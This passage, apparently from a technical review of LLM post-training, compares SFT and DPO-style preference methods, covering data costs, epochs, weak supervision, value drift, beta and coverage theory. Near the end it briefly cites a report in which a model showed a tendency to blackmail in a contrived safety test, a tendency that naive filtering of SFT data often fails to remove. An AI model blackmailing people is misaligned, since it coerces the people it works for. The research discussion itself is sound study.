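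All eight methods did better when they started from a model with some SFT than from the base model. Their scores levelled off at around 10% of UltraChat, where each method reached at least 95% of its score with the full dataset. The remaining gap is hard to distinguish from noise. With all of UltraChat, the stronger methods won about 28% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, so a 5% gap is at most about 1.4 points, and the standard error of a single score is about 0.8 points.

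Ten per cent of UltraChat is still about 20,800 dialogues, more than the largest budget in *Balancing the Budget*. Combined with the 61,135 preference pairs, that gives an SFT share of 25%. The agreement with the earlier result may be a coincidence, since here the SFT data was added to a fixed number of pairs.

The methods differed more when SFT data was scarce. With 1 to 5% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did best. At 3%, ASFT did worse than those two but better than the other methods that score each answer separately, and better than SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) and ORPO. The table lists each method's design and learning rate.

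| Method | How the loss scores answers | Reference model | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | by comparison | yes | $10 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| IPO | by comparison | yes | $10 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| ASFT | separately | no | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| SimPO | by comparison | no | $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| ORPO | by comparison | no | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO | separately | yes | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ |

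Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that DPO and IPO both use a reference model. The shared reference model can't be the whole reason, because APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization Zero), NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) and Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) use one too.

The learning rates may be a simpler explanation. Each method used the settings that had worked best after SFT on all of UltraChat, without retuning for the weaker starting models. DPO and IPO had the highest rate and ASFT the next highest, which matches their order at 3%. A model with little SFT needs to change more, and a higher rate may have helped it do so. This is a conjecture, because rates aren't strictly comparable between different losses, but it is a reason not to choose DPO over ORPO on this evidence alone.

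This experiment also relied entirely on an AI judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues used maths problems with checkable answers to confirm their broader comparison of methods, but they scored the runs with different amounts of SFT only on AlpacaEval 2. If the other 187,000 dialogues improved something the judge doesn't reward, such as factual accuracy, the score would not show it.

Banerjee and colleagues compared their judge, the open model gpt-oss-20b, with two human annotators on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the annotators 72% and 76% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. This is reassuring about random errors, which average out over hundreds of prompts. But the judge could still consistently favour one style of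 answer, which would skew the results, and a small SFT set may be enough to teach a model that style.

### What each split costs

So far every example has counted the same, but an example answer and a preference label have different prices. For $N$ examples with an SFT share of $s$, the bill is

$$C = N\,\big[\,s\,c_{\text{SFT}} + (1-s)\,c_{\text{pref}}\,\big]$$

where $c_{\text{SFT}}$ is the price of an example answer and $c_{\text{pref}}$ the price of a preference pair. For their maths data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 per SFT example and $0.0011 per preference pair at GPT-4o's prices in February 2025. Ten thousand examples then cost:

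| SFT share | Example answers | Preference pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $23.00 | – | $23.00 |
| 50% | $11.50 | $5.50 | $17.00 |
| 25% | $5.75 | $8.25 | $14.00 |
| 10% | $2.30 | $9.90 | $12.20 |
| 0% | – | $11.00 | $11.00 |

Reducing SFT data from 100% to 10% of the training examples nearly halves the cost. Alternatively, a developer with $23 could keep the 10% share and buy about 1,900 example answers and 17,000 preference pairs.

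The last row of the table understates the cost of relying on preference data, because it leaves out the $2.30 spent on 1,000 SFT examples to train the checkpoint that wrote the answers in each pair. A developer starting from nothing would pay $13.30 for the run without SFT. That is more than for the 10% share, where the same 1,000 examples could be used for both the run's SFT and the checkpoint that writes the answers.

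Computing costs add to each of these totals. Raghavendra and colleagues treat them as negligible, at $0.00001 per example. But they also report that training on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, or nearly $0.0002 per example. An extra $1.75 is noticeable on a bill of $12.20, but not on the much larger bill for data written by people.

When humans produce the data, either SFT examples or preference labels can be more expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written SFT example and $0.67 for a human preference label. If SFT examples cost $1.00 each, a dataset of 10,000 examples costs $7,030 when 10% are SFT examples and the rest are preference labels, and $10,000 when all are SFT examples. At $0.50 per SFT example, the mixture costs $6,530 and pure SFT costs $5,000.

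To see how the best split depends on price, they recalculated the cost of each Llama 3.1 8B run on maths and instruction following at SFT-to-preference price ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5. At most of these ratios, the best use of a larger budget was some initial SFT and then mainly preference data. Spending most of the budget on SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or an SFT example was much cheaper than a preference label.

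Wang, Verma and colleagues ran a similar analysis, mainly on maths, with each SFT example costing between one and ten times as much as a preference example. As SFT examples became more expensive, a wider range of splits did nearly as well as the best. They measured the split in money, so at 10:1, spending a quarter of the budget on SFT means that SFT examples make up only about 3% of the data. They left out the runs with no SFT because these consistently did worse than the other splits.

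The source of the data can matter far more than how a developer divides it between supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a human-labelled preference pair at $1.30, compared with about $0.01 for a synthetic helpfulness pair and $0.02 for a synthetic summarisation pair. They used each pair in both stages, so they did not have to divide the data. At every equal budget up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness. Human data did better only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models.

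## Does a better or longer-trained starting model give a better result?

A better starting model usually leads to a better final model, because DPO tends to make small changes and keep most of what the model learned in SFT. For the same reason, mistakes learned in SFT tend to remain unless the preference labels are accurate enough to correct them. But more SFT does not always produce a better starting model, and even the model with the highest SFT score may not be the best one to use for the next stage.

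A developer can try to improve SFT by training for more epochs (passes through the data), using more accurate example answers, or choosing examples that instil different habits and opinions. These changes affect the preference stage differently.

### Training for more epochs

Longer SFT clearly helped DPO on a hard task in software security. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to find vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Each test item pairs code that has a known vulnerability with the same code after its developers fixed it. The model must find the vulnerability in the first version and not report it in the second. A judge model also checks that the explanation matches the real cause, so the model gets no credit for a lucky guess.

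Li and colleagues ran SFT for up to five epochs on example answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. They then started DPO and ORPO from checkpoints (saved copies of the model) with different amounts of SFT. Both methods did better the longer SFT had lasted. Five epochs instead of one gave a relative increase in score of 34.9% for DPO and 14.5% for ORPO.

The final scores below come from eight attempts at each test item.

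| Training | Average success rate | Items solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B as released) | 7.45% | 22.23% |
| SFT | 14.95% | 34.62% |
| ORPO | 15.13% | 36.24% |
| DPO | 16.94% | 40.30% |
| GRPO | 21.08% | 47.01% |

The DPO and ORPO scores probably belong to the five-epoch checkpoints. If so, one epoch of SFT would have given about 12.6% for DPO and 13.2% for ORPO, which fits the finding that ORPO led after one epoch and DPO overtook it later. The extra SFT would then have added about 4 points to DPO's score and 2 to ORPO's. DPO added only 2 points to the SFT model's score, so the length of SFT would have mattered more on this task than whether DPO followed it.

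Li and colleagues conclude that DPO depends more than ORPO on a good SFT model. This makes sense because ORPO's loss includes an SFT term, so it can keep teaching the model what a short SFT run missed. Another possible explanation is that, in their pipeline, DPO's preference pairs come from the SFT model's own answers, while ORPO's normally come from the larger teacher model. A piece of code yields a DPO pair only if the SFT model analyses it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. If they drew fresh pairs from each checkpoint, longer SFT would have given DPO better data as well as a better starting model.

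An older result suggests the opposite. When Tunstall and colleagues varied the length of both stages for Zephyr, the best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.00 after one epoch of DPO. The model ranked the training pairs perfectly after that first epoch, which is a standard sign of overfitting, yet its benchmark scores kept improving. But longer DPO training made the model worse if SFT had lasted more than one epoch.

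This is a reason for caution about combining long SFT with long DPO, but the effect is fairly small. Extending DPO from one epoch to three gained only a third of a point on an 80-question benchmark, so losses on the same scale are hard to measure precisely.

The two results are compatible if longer SFT helps only while the model is still learning the task. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a tenth of UltraChat was nearly enough for chat, so Zephyr probably had little left to learn from a second epoch of SFT. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, still failed about 85% of the time on vulnerability detection after SFT. The experiments differ in their models, data and tests, so this is only a plausible explanation. Li and colleagues stopped at five epochs, so their results don't show when more SFT would stop helping DPO.

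Feng and Yang also varied the length of SFT before DPO in their small GPT-2 experiment on matching Quora questions. Accuracy was 89.77% when DPO followed three epochs of SFT and 90.05% when it followed nine. The difference is about 113 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set, and they ran each version only once. They chose DPO's learning rate and beta using the nine-epoch checkpoint, which may have favoured that version.

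Even a larger gap would be weak evidence about DPO, because the paper's version of the DPO loss is the SFT loss scaled differently. Both runs in effect continued SFT at a lower learning rate.

### Unreliable example answers

Training for longer doesn't help if the example answers are wrong. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied what happens when the people supervising a model can't do the task reliably. In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for those people. On GSM8K, for example, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on correct solutions and had it solve other problems, often wrongly. Those solutions became the SFT data for the larger Mistral 7B. A classifier built from Gemma 2B also labelled which answer in each preference pair was better.

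SFT worked fairly well despite the errors. Mistral became more accurate than the Gemma solutions it was trained on, though less accurate than when it was trained on correct solutions. This left plenty of room for improvement, but DPO added almost nothing. Accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and fell to 34.1% after four, with new answers and comparisons in each round. Accuracy also fell over four rounds of IPO and of two DPO variants designed for noisy labels. Ye and colleagues suggest that those variants assume random errors, whereas a weak supervisor repeats the same kinds of mistake.

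To separate the effect of bad examples from that of bad comparisons, they replaced the classifier with a perfect judge that checked each answer against the true solution. DPO then improved the same flawed SFT model, which shows that it can correct for poor SFT data if the comparisons are good. It was still more effective when SFT had used only correct solutions.

This result depends heavily on beta, because a lower value lets DPO move the model further from its reference. A large shift can undo an error that SFT has ingrained if the preference label is right, but it makes a bad answer far more likely if the label is wrong.

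With perfect comparisons, Ye and colleagues found that lower values of beta consistently gave better results. With unreliable comparisons, lower values made the model worse, and only a suitably high beta improved it. They attribute this to overoptimisation, in which a model fits the labels better while its answers stop improving or get worse. A high beta limits the damage but also prevents the large changes needed to correct the SFT model.

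Their alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses comparisons to correct the SFT data. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the SFT data into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it has not seen, since it may repeat memorised mistakes on the prompts it trained on.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
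4. Replace the answers that lose, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset, starting with the comparisons in which the supervisor is most confident.
5. Train a new model on the corrected dataset, starting again from the base model.

The data improves as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. The supervisor is still necessary, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without any comparison. With the same unreliable classifier, the two methods gave these accuracies on GSM8K:

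| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

ILR also beat DPO when Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, and on tests of database queries and safe instruction following. ILR requires more computation because every round needs three SFT runs.

The comparison between ILR and DPO isn't entirely even. Each new ILR model moved much further from the original SFT model than the DPO model did, which Ye and colleagues attribute to retraining on new data from scratch. But the 7B and 70B models trained at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-4}$ for SFT and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for DPO, which could explain part of the difference. A higher rate might not have improved DPO's results, though, because loosening its regularisation made them worse when the preference comparisons were unreliable.

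They then repeated the experiment with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 everyday instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described a forest missing from maps. ILR replaced this with a correct explanation from the model. ILR kept improving Llama 3 70B over two rounds, while DPO with a low beta improved it quickly and then levelled off.

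The human results looked most like the simulations with bad examples and good comparisons. Even in a hurry, people could apparently recognise a better answer to an everyday question. So the evidence that DPO fails completely when comparisons are also bad comes from the simulations. How often real annotators are that unreliable depends on the task.

Accurate example answers can also make poor training data. Li and colleagues compared two ways of getting DeepSeek-R1 to write analyses of vulnerable code. In rejection sampling, it analysed the code unaided and they discarded its wrong answers. In rationalisation, it also saw a description of the vulnerability and the developers' fix, and wrote an explanation that led to the known answer. SFT on the rejection-sampled analyses produced scores about three times as high as SFT on the rationalised ones.

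The model trained on rationalised analyses learned to report vulnerabilities that were not in the code. During training, its teacher had used information that the code alone did not provide, and the smaller model copied the confident conclusions without any way to reach them. Keeping only the final answers, without the reasoning, raised the score by 37%, but left it well below the score from rejection sampling.

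Preference training may not repair this kind of damage. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with two published recipes that combine rationalised data with preference optimisation. The resulting models scored 5.36% and 4.63%, below the 7.45% that Qwen3-4B scored before any training. The two recipes differ from Li and colleagues' own in other ways, so the SFT data may not be the only cause.

### Opinions and habits from SFT

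SFT also affects what a model says on questions that have no correct answer. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked this with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. For a topic $T$ and a stance $s$, the measure is

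$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_T,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{X}_T$ is the set of questions on the topic, $y$ is an answer from the model, and $p$ is GPT-4o's estimate. The drift over a training stage is the value at the end minus the value at the start. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time. The measure captures the positions a model expresses, which is what "values" means in this study.

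SFT changed those positions quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. After SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Llama 3 3B's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. After SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, that probability barely changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the content of the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach a view on immigration.

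Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, using DPO, SimPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method common in RLHF. The table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

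They describe these changes as minimal or non-existent, which is too strong. None is as large as the 0.38 shift from SFT on WildChat, but SimPO's shift on climate change is larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration after SFT on Alpaca. DPO's shifts are smaller, at most 0.13.

The preference data explains much of this stability. Chosen and rejected answers in popular datasets usually differ in style or length and seldom take opposite positions, so training on them does little to change a model's stance. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When the supportive answer was always the chosen one, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO did not change it.

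DPO can therefore change a model's expressed opinions a great deal when the pairs disagree on those opinions. The starting model still matters, because DPO moved Llama only part of the way towards opposing immigration when they reversed the labels. In the DPO loss, a lower beta lets the model move further from the reference model, but they write that it holds the model closer.

Much larger models show a similar pattern. In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. The two versions of each model got very similar results on safety evaluations. This surprised the researchers, who caution that it may not apply to other model families. The later stages of Gemini's training also include reinforcement learning, so this isn't a test of DPO.

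If SFT causes an unwanted behaviour, the obvious remedy is to clean the SFT data. Tunstall and colleagues did this for Zephyr. After SFT on all of UltraChat, their model made capitalisation errors and began answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation in the data and removed the unwanted replies before training the final model.

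Broader traits seem harder to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that filtering out SFT examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it examines include confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. A tendency to blackmail may come from examples that contain no blackmail, which would make its source harder to search for than a stock phrase. If so, a developer can't count on cleaner SFT data to fix every problem that DPO doesn't.

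### Choosing a starting model by its SFT score

Developers commonly start the next stage from the SFT checkpoint with the highest score. For DPO, the available evidence mostly supports this. In the vulnerability experiments, higher scores after SFT went with higher scores after DPO.

The gain from DPO is a less useful guide, because a model can gain more and still finish with lower accuracy. When Feng and Yang trained GPT-2 with LoRA, DPO raised its accuracy from 87.70% to 88.48%. When they trained all the weights, DPO raised it from 89.87% to 90.05%. The LoRA model gained about four times as much but finished 1.57 percentage points lower.

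A model's earlier training can also matter more than any SFT a developer adds. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, tried to specialise the small LLaMA-3.2-3B in statistics. When they started from the base model, it failed to develop meaningful statistical reasoning, even after instruction tuning, further SFT and preference training. The same kind of specialisation worked when they started from the released instruction-following version. They used LoRA for SFT, so heavier training might have improved the base model more.

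Choosing the checkpoint with the highest SFT score is less reliable when reinforcement learning comes next. Li and colleagues found that GRPO needed some SFT. But the model's score after GRPO was 9.1% lower in relative terms when training started from the five-epoch checkpoint than from the three-epoch one, even though the five-epoch checkpoint scored higher before GRPO. They cite two other recent studies which suggest that high-scoring SFT models are not always the best starting points for reinforcement learning.

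Their explanation is that too much SFT makes a model's answers less varied. GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when all of the model's answers to it earn the same reward. In one example, a Linux driver requested memory and never checked whether the request had succeeded. After three epochs of SFT, GRPO produced a model that considered that the request might fail and found the vulnerability, but after five epochs it did not. DPO is less affected because its pairs already exist when training begins, although an SFT model that always gives the same answer would be a poor source of pairs.

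## What does the DPO solution inherit from its reference model?

The ideal DPO solution rescales the reference model's probabilities. An answer the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, and one it rarely gives becomes common only if judges prefer it clearly enough. In practice, training stops well short of this solution, and the trained model usually keeps more of the reference model's ranking of answers than the ideal solution would.

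### The ideal solution

RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved from its reference. It is zero only when the two are identical.

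Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution in a few steps. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into something to minimise, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, both terms fit into a single logarithm, $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator doesn't sum to one over all answers, so they divide it by its total, $Z(x)$, to get a proper distribution:

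$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the minimum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

The reference probability is a factor in this product, so an answer whose reference probability is zero also has an ideal probability of zero, whatever its reward. Rafailov and colleagues assume a non-zero reference probability for every answer when they prove that DPO can represent any reward. Language models satisfy this assumption in principle, because they normally give every token some probability. But a long answer of an unfamiliar kind can have a probability so close to zero that its difference from zero hardly matters.

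To use the formula, one has to turn rewards into judgements. The Bradley–Terry model, on which DPO relies, gives the probability that judges prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ as

$$p = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a} + e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Combining this with the ideal solution removes both the rewards and $Z(x)$. The result appears in Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*:

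$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose beta is 0.1, and for some maths problem the reference model gives a short answer with probability 0.5 and a step-by-step answer with probability 0.0001. The short answer is 5,000 times as likely. For DPO to make the two equally likely, the step-by-step answer's reward must be higher by $0.1 \times \ln 5000$, or about 0.85, which means judges prefer it about 70% of the time. If SFT has moved the probabilities to 0.3 for the short answer and 0.2 for the step-by-step one, a preference of 51% is enough. A reward gap of 0.85 would then make the step-by-step answer about 3,300 times as likely as the short one.

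The required preference depends heavily on beta:

| Beta | Reference probabilities 0.5 and 0.0001 | Reference probabilities 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | 50.1% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 55% |

Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

In the ideal DPO solution at the default beta, a fairly modest preference for a response makes up for its being 5,000 times less likely than the alternative under the reference model. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why DPO made so little progress on GSM8K from a base model, even with a lower beta.

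The formula assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, which developers usually can't check. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, drop that assumption and work directly with the distributions of chosen answers, $\pi_w$, and rejected answers, $\pi_l$. If the two answers in each pair are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

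The DPO solution still has the reference model's probability as a factor, but this cancels out when beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model. The solution is then the distribution of chosen answers, which is also what SFT on those answers aims at.

### Coverage

The example shows what happens to one answer. Coverage extends the idea to all the answers that a good model might produce. A reference model covers another model well if it gives reasonable probability to everything the other model would write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure this with the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities:

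$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. In the example, a model that always gave the step-by-step answer would have a ratio of 10,000 for that answer before SFT and 5 after it.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that the bound holds for every possible model $\pi$. For online reinforcement learning, the bound only has to hold for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The requirements differ because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and measures change from the reference only on those, while online methods have the model write new answers during training and apply the KL penalty to them.

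The proof uses three possible answers, of which the reference model produces only two. Suppose, for illustration, that the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C, and that A and B are equally good. The best model is then identical to the reference. Now consider a model that gives A and B 0.45 each and C the remaining 0.1. The log-ratios of A and B have fallen by the same amount, so their difference is still zero and the DPO loss is unchanged. With beta at 0.1, this model's implied rewards for A and B are wrong by only about 0.01. But one in ten of its answers is now C, which the reference model never produces, and the preference data contains no evidence of whether C is any good.

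An online method would sample C regularly, and the KL penalty would push its probability back down. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the online solution's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. The DPO solution's divergence from the reference model can be infinite.

Online reinforcement learning can still need SFT, because a model has to write a good answer before it can be rewarded for it. GRPO did much worse without SFT on the dynamic programming problems. The theorems are also worst-case bounds, so they show that DPO can go wrong where coverage is poor, but not how often it will.

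Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples to DPO. They call the method Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It needs no labels for the new samples, because the penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting from SFT on human-written summaries and using three random seeds:

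| Model | Method | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The penalty kept the model closer to its reference and improved the summaries, as the theory suggests, but PPO still had a higher win rate.

Another way to improve coverage is to collect new preference pairs as the model changes. In on-policy DPO, the current model writes a batch of answer pairs, an annotator labels them, DPO updates the model, and the cycle repeats. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that each round can give the next one more informative data, because the updated model writes good answers more often. If $C$ is the coverage constant and $\varepsilon$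 the acceptable error, the number of pairs required grows roughly as

$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{on-policy: } C \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as many pairs if they all come from the starting model, but only about twice as many if each round uses fresh pairs.

A poor starting model is a disadvantage in both cases, since $C$ multiplies both expressions. The on-policy guarantee holds only if each batch is larger than a threshold set by $C$. Kim and colleagues also assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and they use a simplified model in which each answer's log-probability depends linearly on a fixed set of features. The result explains why fresh pairs help, but a developer can't use it to work out how many to collect for an actual language model.

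The offline result applies to pairs written by the starting model. Kim and colleagues note that if another model wrote the pairs, that model's coverage matters instead. Public datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models, may therefore contain good answers that a base model would almost never write. But if the base model is the reference, its low probability for those answers still enters the DPO solution.

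If the data contains no good answers, DPO has no direct signal to promote them. Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in a comparison. This result can't hold exactly for a neural network, because one set of weights produces every answer. Song and colleagues give a small example with shared features in which DPO can raise the probability of the best answer even though it isn't in the data. Shared weights can just as well raise the probability of bad answers.

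### How often DPO reverses the reference model's ranking

Chen and colleagues tested how closely real models approach the ideal solution by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs for which a model gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Zephyr, the Mistral model trained with SFT and then DPO, reached 42% on one validation set. Perfect optimisation from the same reference model would have given between 90% and 100%, depending on beta.

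Some of this gap comes from length, because each extra token lowers an answer's total probability and chosen answers are usually longer. With probabilities adjusted for length, Zephyr scored 54%, still far below the ideal range of 86% to 100%.

To see how the gap arises, they trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, with three random seeds each. In the Pythia run, which they describe in detail, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. By the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model ranked wrongly.

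They also derive how low the loss on a pair must go before the ranking changes. If the rejected answer starts with a log-probability $c$ higher than the chosen one, the model ranks the pair correctly only when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With beta at 0.1, a gap of 5 requires the loss on that pair to fall from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.47. A gap of 50, which is possible when two long answers differ in length, requires it to fall to 0.007. The model can lower its average loss considerably by improving on other pairs without getting near 0.007 on this one.

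The ideal solution also assumes that the data contains the true proportion of judges who prefer each answer, but most datasets give only one label per pair. Taken literally, a single label means that all judges agree, which makes the ideal ratio between the two answers' probabilities infinite. Training to the exact minimum of the loss would therefore be a bad idea. Stopping early limits the damage, but it also leaves many pairs in the order the reference model gave them.

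SFT on the chosen answers barely raised ranking accuracy in the several pretrained models Chen and colleagues tested, so it did little to correct the order before DPO. SFT never shows the model which answers are worse, and much of what it teaches about a chosen answer also applies to a rejected answer of the same kind. In the maths example, SFT helps because the two answers differ in kind. It would help much less if both were step-by-step solutions and one contained an arithmetic error.

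A model that ranks a pair of answers wrongly may still be good, because it can write countless other answers, and DPO may improve those while leaving the pair in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. During DPO training of Pythia 2.8B, ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's own answers rose together at first. Once the weights had moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

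In real training, the formula for the ideal solution reliably predicts the direction of change but not its size. A better reference probability or a lower beta does make a wrong ranking easier to correct, as the formula predicts. But a 70% preference won't necessarily make the step-by-step answer as common as the short one, because that depends on how many pairs show the difference and how long training lasts.

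### Choosing beta and the reference model

A lower beta corrects more rankings. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran DPO on UltraFeedback with two models that had already been through SFT, the Zephyr project's Mistral 7B and Tulu 2 7B, which is based on Llama 2. Scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and accuracy is the share of validation pairs ranked correctly.

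| Beta | Mistral score | Mistral accuracy | Tulu score | Tulu accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Accuracy rises with each row of the table, while the scores peak and then fall, much as they did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The best beta was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, well below the commonly used 0.1. But the best setting for one model made the other worse than it was before DPO, so a developer can't simply copy a low value from another model.

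The damage at low beta is concentrated in a few tokens. The end-of-sequence token's probability fell the most, by more than 10,000-fold on average, and a lower beta generally led to longer answers. The penalty applies to the answer as a whole and does little to prevent an extreme change in a single token.

Liu and colleagues found that removing the reference model altogether gave worse results. They trained Mistral with the reference probabilities deleted from the DPO loss, and it scored 12.84 at its best setting, compared with 16.25 for DPO, with answers about twice as long. This is evidence only against that particular loss, since SimPO, which also omits the reference model but adjusts for length, often outperforms DPO.

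If the solution inherits so much from the reference, a stronger reference should give a better result. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the starting model the same and replacing only the frozen reference with either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on the same benchmark, or Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best score across values of beta.

| Reference model | Mistral 7B in training | Tulu 2 7B in training |
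|---|---|---|
| The model's own SFT version | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral Instruct | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

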